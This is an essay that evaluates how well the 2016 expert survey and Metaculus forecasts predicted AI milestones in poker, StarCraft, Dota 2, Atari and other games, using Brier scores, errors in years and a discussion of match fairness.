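Levermore used only the answers from the fixed-probabilities group. He checked whether AI had publicly done each task by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a year to build a system, he counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years. For each milestone, he took the highest of the three probabilities whose date fell within that period. The median StarCraft dates were 2, 5 and 10 years, so StarCraft counts as a 50% forecast. The median poker dates were 1, 3 and 5.5 years, so poker is the only 90% forecast on the list.

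Readers can recalculate the score from his published table. For a milestone with a 10% forecast, the squared error is 0.9², or 0.81, if AI meets it and 0.01 if AI misses it.

| Forecast | Milestones | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

The overall score is 0.21, which is the total of 6.80 divided by 32. Most of the total comes from six milestones that AI met although researchers had thought it unlikely, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. None of the six tests how well a program plays a game. Poker adds 0.01 to the total and StarCraft adds 0.25, so the overall score is hardly evidence about either.

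A 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so Levermore's verdict on StarCraft could not affect the Brier score he calculated. He posted the same analysis on the forum LessWrong as *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, and noted there that he had edited it on 3 March 2023 after rethinking two milestones. He had first counted StarCraft as met, but not the task of explaining a program's moves to a novice. Reversing both verdicts left the number of milestones met at 10 but raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, entirely because of the explanation task.

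Both versions of the post now give 0.21 in their summaries, though the old 0.19 remains further down the LessWrong version. They also differ slightly on how the researchers would have scored if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away. The LessWrong version gives 0.26 throughout, while the AI Impacts version gives 0.26 in one place and 0.27 in another. These slips don't matter much in what Levermore calls a quickly produced blog post. Levermore's change of verdict is more interesting, because it came more than three years after AlphaStar's last published games and was based on a different view of who counts as "the best human players" rather than on a new result.

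Levermore concludes that the forecasts were well centred, since later dates would have scored 0.26 and dates 1.5 times closer would have scored 0.29. Applying his rule to the published table gives about 0.24 and 0.25 instead. The researchers' own dates still score best, but moving them in either direction worsens the score by about the same amount.

A score of 0.21 is also only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 that someone would have got by giving every milestone the same 28% chance (9 out of 32). The researchers were about right on how many milestones AI would meet, but on this measure they did little better than that uniform forecast at picking which ones. Levermore acknowledges that his rounding partly explains this. If the researchers gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within six, he counted it as a 10% forecast, though they presumably thought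 it had a much better chance than that by five and a half years.

To compare forecasts with outcomes, Zhang and colleagues took the researchers' combined probability that each milestone on their shorter list would be met by January 2022. They then simulated outcomes from those probabilities 10,000 times. An average of 3.92 milestones were met, and 95% of the simulations gave between one and seven. The actual number was two, towards the low end of that range.

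Those two milestones were poker and Atari. Levermore counted poker but not Atari, so poker is the only milestone that counts as met in both scorings. Some of the difference comes from the cut-off dates, since Levermore's was 13 months later and most of his ten milestones involve language or code. Zhang and colleagues thought that several language tasks might already be feasible in 2022, but knew of nobody who had tested the latest models on them.

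StarCraft remains unmet under both scorings. However, AI Impacts, which published one version of Levermore's post, also has a page that dates superhuman StarCraft to 2018. On that page, Korzekwa (2020) estimates how long programs took to pass through the range of human ability. His table has them going from beginner to "superhuman" between 1998 and 2018, based on AlphaStar's win over MaNa. In the text, he rates AlphaStar only at "a broadly high professional level" and notes that beating MaNa, who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, did not make it the stronger player in general. The text is more reliable than the table. By the date in Korzekwa's table, the surveyed researchers' forecast was more than two years too late, while Levermore's table shows the same milestone still unmet in 2023.

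### The errors in years

The table below compares each forecast with a loose event, which meets an easier reading of the milestone, and a strict one. Survey dates count from the end of May 2016, the midpoint of the survey. For StarCraft, the strict event must meet the full survey wording, including the condition that the AI plays from a video of the screen.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Error against the loose event | Error against the strict event |
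|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on poker, plain median | End of May 2019 | 2.3 years too late (Libratus, January 2017) | 0.1 years too early (Pluribus, July 2019) |
| Researchers on poker, averaged distributions | Start of 2020 | 2.9 years too late | 0.5 years too late |
| Researchers on poker, median parameters | Mid-2021 | 4.3 years too late | 1.9 years too late |
| Researchers on StarCraft, plain median | End of May 2021 | 2.4 years too late (MaNa, December 2018) | At least 2.5 years too early (not met by November 2023) |
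| Researchers on StarCraft, averaged distributions | Mid-2022 | 3.4 years too late | At least 1.5 years too early |
| Researchers on StarCraft, median parameters | Spring 2023 | Over 4 years too late | At least 0.5 years too early |
| Metaculus on StarCraft | 8 August 2019 | 0.6 years too late (MaNa) | Not asked |
| Metaculus on Dota 2 | August 2018 | 0.1 years too early (first professional team, October 2018) | 0.6 years too early (OG, April 2019) |
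| Metaculus on Diplomacy | 20 November 2025 | Forecast made after Cicero | Too early, by an unknown amount |

Libratus finished its match at the end of January 2017, two years and four months before the plain median date. Pluribus appeared about six weeks after that date, so the plain median was almost exactly right for six-player poker.

For StarCraft, all three methods of combining the answers give a date that was too late under the loose standard and too early under the strict one. The errors under the strict standard are minimums. The last firm check is from November 2023, when the Metaculus question about beating a top-10 player closed without such a win, and the survey milestone is at least as hard. No program seems to have met the milestone's full wording since. If that is right, the plain median was already more than five years too early as of October 2026, and the milestone had also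 not been met by the end of May 2026, the date by which the median researcher was 90% sure it would be.

The survey called a task feasible if a lab could do it in less than a year, and applying that definition moves these errors by up to a year. Brown and Sandholm had Libratus ready in January 2017, so it was feasible from early 2016, before the survey opened. If two-player poker counts, the researchers were forecasting something that was already feasible. Only a few of them can have given that answer, since three-quarters put the 50% date at two years or more. Allowing a year for Pluribus in the same way makes the plain median ten months too late instead of six weeks too early. This adjustment is generous to the labs, because it assumes that a lab starting in early 2016 would have found the ideas that made Libratus work, and we know only that one lab did.

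People who read about the survey in the news could easily have expected later dates. Lubin, reporting on it for the website Inverse, wrote that bots would probably be able to win the World Series of Poker "after four years" and beat people at StarCraft after six. Those are the averaged figures of 3.6 and 6 years, rounded, and they count from 2016, when the survey took place. But the paper came out in 2017, and a reader who counted from then would have expected the poker win in 2021 and the StarCraft win in 2023.

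### How surprised the forecasters should have been

An error in years doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. A two-year error is a bad mistake for someone who was sure of the date, but an ordinary one for someone who gave a ten-year range.

The median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at poker within one year, by the end of May 2017. Libratus won four months before that date. If its win counts, it came when most researchers thought success very unlikely. AlphaStar beat MaNa two and a half years after the survey, between the 10% date (two years) and the 50% date (five years). A straight line between those points gives about a 17% chance of success by then, so the researchers had allowed for something like it.

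Linear interpolation gives about a 70% chance that the strict StarCraft milestone would be feasible by November 2023, so its absence then was not remarkable. The median researcher would have put the chance above 90% by October 2026.

The other half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their first deadline, ten years after the survey, has now passed. They gave poker a 70% chance of being feasible by then. It almost certainly was, so the squared error is 0.09. They gave StarCraft 70% or 55%, depending on which published figure is right. If it was still not feasible in mid-2026, as on the strict reading, the squared error is 0.49 or 0.30. Levermore could not score these answers in 2023, but he did check whether the fixed-years framing produced later forecasts, as the survey's organisers had said it consistently did. Of the ten milestones he checked, the framing produced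 later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

Forecasts of a single match can look much worse than forecasts of a date. At odds of 4 to 1 against, bettors gave Libratus at most a 20% chance of winning, and a 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 because it won. The Metaculus crowd's 89% forecast for OpenAI Five at The International scored 0.79, although the program beat a professional team only about six weeks later. Zhang and colleagues call a case like this a "close-call counterfactual". In their example, a forecaster expects an event by 7 July and it happens on 14 July. A yes-or-no score counts the forecast as wrong, although it was nearly right. This is one of their reasons for fitting a curve over all dates.

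### When nobody builds the system

Levermore thinks his count is probably too low, because labs may have achieved things without announcing them. The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes it much easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. A success before the predicted date can show that the forecast was too late, but if the date passes without a success, somebody can always say that no lab tried.

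The median researcher gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years, yet Zhang and colleagues and Levermore both found the milestone unmet. According to Zhang and colleagues, university groups, which have far less computing power than the big companies, have won the annual competition in most years. Perhaps a large lab could have met the milestone easily but had other priorities. The competition's organisers suspect instead that the task is not yet feasible, because programs see only video of the game and deep learning is poorly suited to it.

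Either explanation could also account for what happened in StarCraft. DeepMind published AlphaStar's Grandmaster result and never trained the program to play from the screen. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition soon after it beat the world champions, and Meta did not follow Cicero's league games with a match against leading Diplomacy players. Each lab stopped at a result that it could reasonably announce as a success. The remaining work, such as adding 100 heroes or reading pixels, would have been expensive and made a less exciting headline.

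I therefore doubt that a lab needed until 2026 to meet the strict StarCraft milestone. It might well have done so by 2021 or 2022 if it had kept going, in which case the survey's dates were about right. But the difficulty of the last part of a problem tends to become clear only when someone attempts it. OpenAI's experiments suggested that extra heroes would be easy to add, but its attempt to add eight before the OG match failed.

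The labs' choice of games could make the early successes a misleading measure of the whole field. Labs picked poker, StarCraft and Dota 2 partly because they thought they could win, and then concentrated people and computing power on them. A researcher in 2016 who forecast ordinary progress might have been wrong only about where labs would put their effort. Under the survey's definition, respondents were supposed to avoid this problem by ignoring whether a lab would choose to do the task, but it's doubtful that many people can do that in the few seconds they spend on a question.

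### The games that people remember

People discuss these four games because AI did well at them, so they are a poor sample for judging whether forecasters were too pessimistic. The survey's tasks are a fairer sample because Grace and colleagues chose them before anyone knew the results. Seven of the 32 tasks involved playing games. The table gives the median answer for each of the seven, in years from 2016, and the two published verdicts.

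| Task | 50% date | Levermore, February 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | Met | Met |
| Angry Birds | 4 years | Not met | Not met |
| StarCraft II | 5 years | Not met | Not met |
| Atari after 20 minutes of practice | 5 years | Not met | Not scored |
| Go with as little practice as a human | 8.5 years | Not met | Not scored |
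| All Atari games | 10 years | Not met | Met in March 2020 |
| A randomly chosen computer game | 10 years | Not met | Not scored |

Four of these had 50% dates within Levermore's five and a half years, but he counts only poker as met. By his rounding, the seven forecasts add up to 2.7 expected successes, but he recorded only one. This shortfall is the basis for his finding that progress in games was slower than predicted.

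The finding is fragile because it depends largely on Atari. If Zhang and colleagues are right to count it, AI met two of the seven, which is close to 2.7. The two scorings may differ because DeepMind's program played a standard set of 57 Atari games, not every one released. If counted, Atari would also be the survey's largest pessimistic error, since the program appeared six years before the median date.

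Even if the forecasts for all four games had erred in the same direction, that would be weak evidence of a systematic bias. Four independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too early or too late, would all err in the same direction one time in eight. These four also aren't independent. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both relied on reinforcement learning with enormous amounts of computing power, and appeared within months of each other. Noam Brown worked on Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero. If forecasters underestimated what self-play could do with enough computing power, that one mistake would make their forecasts too late for several games.

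Volz and Naujoks distinguish a milestone, one narrow problem under fixed conditions, from a benchmark, a set of tests covering different abilities. A program may pass a milestone because of any of its parts or because of the conditions. So even a perfect score for forecasting one milestone is weak evidence that the forecaster understood how AI was progressing.

### Whether an unfair match can settle a forecast

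Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a program and a person can be completely fair. That would seem to make every error above meaningless. They list seven ways the two sides can be unequal. Their paper covers backgammon, chess, Go and video games but not poker, so poker is a useful test of their argument.

| Kind of fairness | What it requires | In the poker matches |
|---|---|---|
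| Input | The same information in the same form | Equal: each side gets its own cards, the shared cards and the bets |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | Equal in effect: fast or precise clicking wins nothing |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | Unequal: the programs practised on far more hands than a person could play |
| Knowledge | The same prepared material | Unequal: Libratus could look up a stored strategy |
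| Compute | The same processing power | Unequal, and hard to measure in a human brain |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fatigue and nerves | Unequal: only the humans could tire over 20 days |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the everyday world | Hardly relevant |

The poker matches fail on four of the seven, so Canaan and colleagues are right that they were not completely fair. Still, Libratus was clearly better at poker than its opponents. As Canaan and colleagues explain, rules for contests between people usually deal only with inputs and outputs, for example by banning certain drugs or dividing boxers by weight, and players treat the rest as skill. Nobody calls a chess champion unfair for having studied more openings or for staying calm. By this standard, the poker matches were fair.

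The difference in scale is a good objection to saying that Libratus learns as well as a person does. No human has practised a thousand times as much as a rival, and tournaments don't let players consult a database at the table. But the forecasts were only about whether programs would play better than people, and the objection doesn't apply to that. Canaan and colleagues mainly argue against inferring human-level intelligence from winning a game, and their argument works well against that inference.

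StarCraft is harder to judge because the AI and its human opponents had different inputs and outputs. Canaan and colleagues borrow a test from researchers planning a soccer match between robots and people, who wanted rules that would preserve "the essence of the game". Bluffing and reading bets are the essence of poker, and the matches kept both. StarCraft players have to divide limited attention and a limited number of actions among several places at once, which is arguably a large part of the game. The December 2018 version of AlphaStar could view the whole map and act in bursts of high speed, so it was playing a slightly different game.

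There is a reasonable argument for overlooking this. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* describes StarCraft 2 in terms of continuous play, a huge number of possible actions, hidden enemies and long-term strategy. AlphaStar had to handle all of these, and none depends on reading a screen. Canaan and colleagues also argue that if everyone insisted on pixels, no video game result could count until computer vision was essentially solved. They think researchers should accept easier inputs at first, and expect later work to remove the advantages. DeepMind partly did this when it added a camera and a speed limit.

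But the surveyed researchers answered a question that specified video of the screen as the input and set no speed limit. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore require AlphaStar to play from video but not penalize its speed, even if players cared more about the speed.

### The best case for each verdict

Several results suggest that forecasters were **too pessimistic**. Libratus won eight months after the survey, before the date to which the median researcher gave even a 10% chance, and despite odds of at least 4 to 1 against it. DeepMind's Atari program came six years before the median date. AlphaStar beat MaNa before the middle half of the Metaculus crowd's forecast range began. Canaan and colleagues wrote in their first draft that humans still had a clear advantage at StarCraft, and had to add AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's wins before publication. The definition of feasibility makes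 the survey forecasts even later.

This case relies on the easier reading of all three forecasts. It accepts two-player poker in place of the World Series of Poker, a win over MaNa in place of a win over the world's best StarCraft II player, and 57 Atari games in place of all of them.

Several results support the view that the forecasts were about right. For poker, the one milestone that both scorings count as met, the plain median was within two months of Pluribus, the better match for a tournament with more than two players at a table. For StarCraft, the predicted dates fall between the first win over a professional and a feat that no program has clearly achieved, so an intermediate standard would leave a small error. The Metaculus crowd's prediction was about seven months too late for one game and eight months too early for another. Across the survey, the number of milestones met was close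 to the number expected.

Levermore's total is right partly because its errors cancel, with language tasks arriving earlier than forecast and games later. The poker forecast is accurate under only one of the three methods for combining answers, and only if one ignores the year that the definition of "feasible" allows.

Forecasters look **too optimistic** if every question is read literally. The full StarCraft milestone appears to be unmet after the date by which forecasters gave it a 90% chance, and AI had not beaten the best Angry Birds players by the 90% date for that task. Levermore counts only one of the four game tasks that researchers thought more likely than not by the end of 2021 as met. People who forecast after seeing AlphaStar, such as the former champion Zhou Hang and Korzekwa's acquaintances, also gave dates that seem to have been too early. The Metaculus crowd was far too confident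 about The International and has repeatedly pushed back its date for superhuman Diplomacy.

However, most of the missing successes are in games that no large lab was still trying to win. This objection is much weaker for the Dota 2 forecast, because OpenAI was trying as hard as it could. It also does little to excuse Zhou Hang or the Metaculus forecasters on Diplomacy, who were predicting what AI would actually do and so had to allow for labs losing interest.
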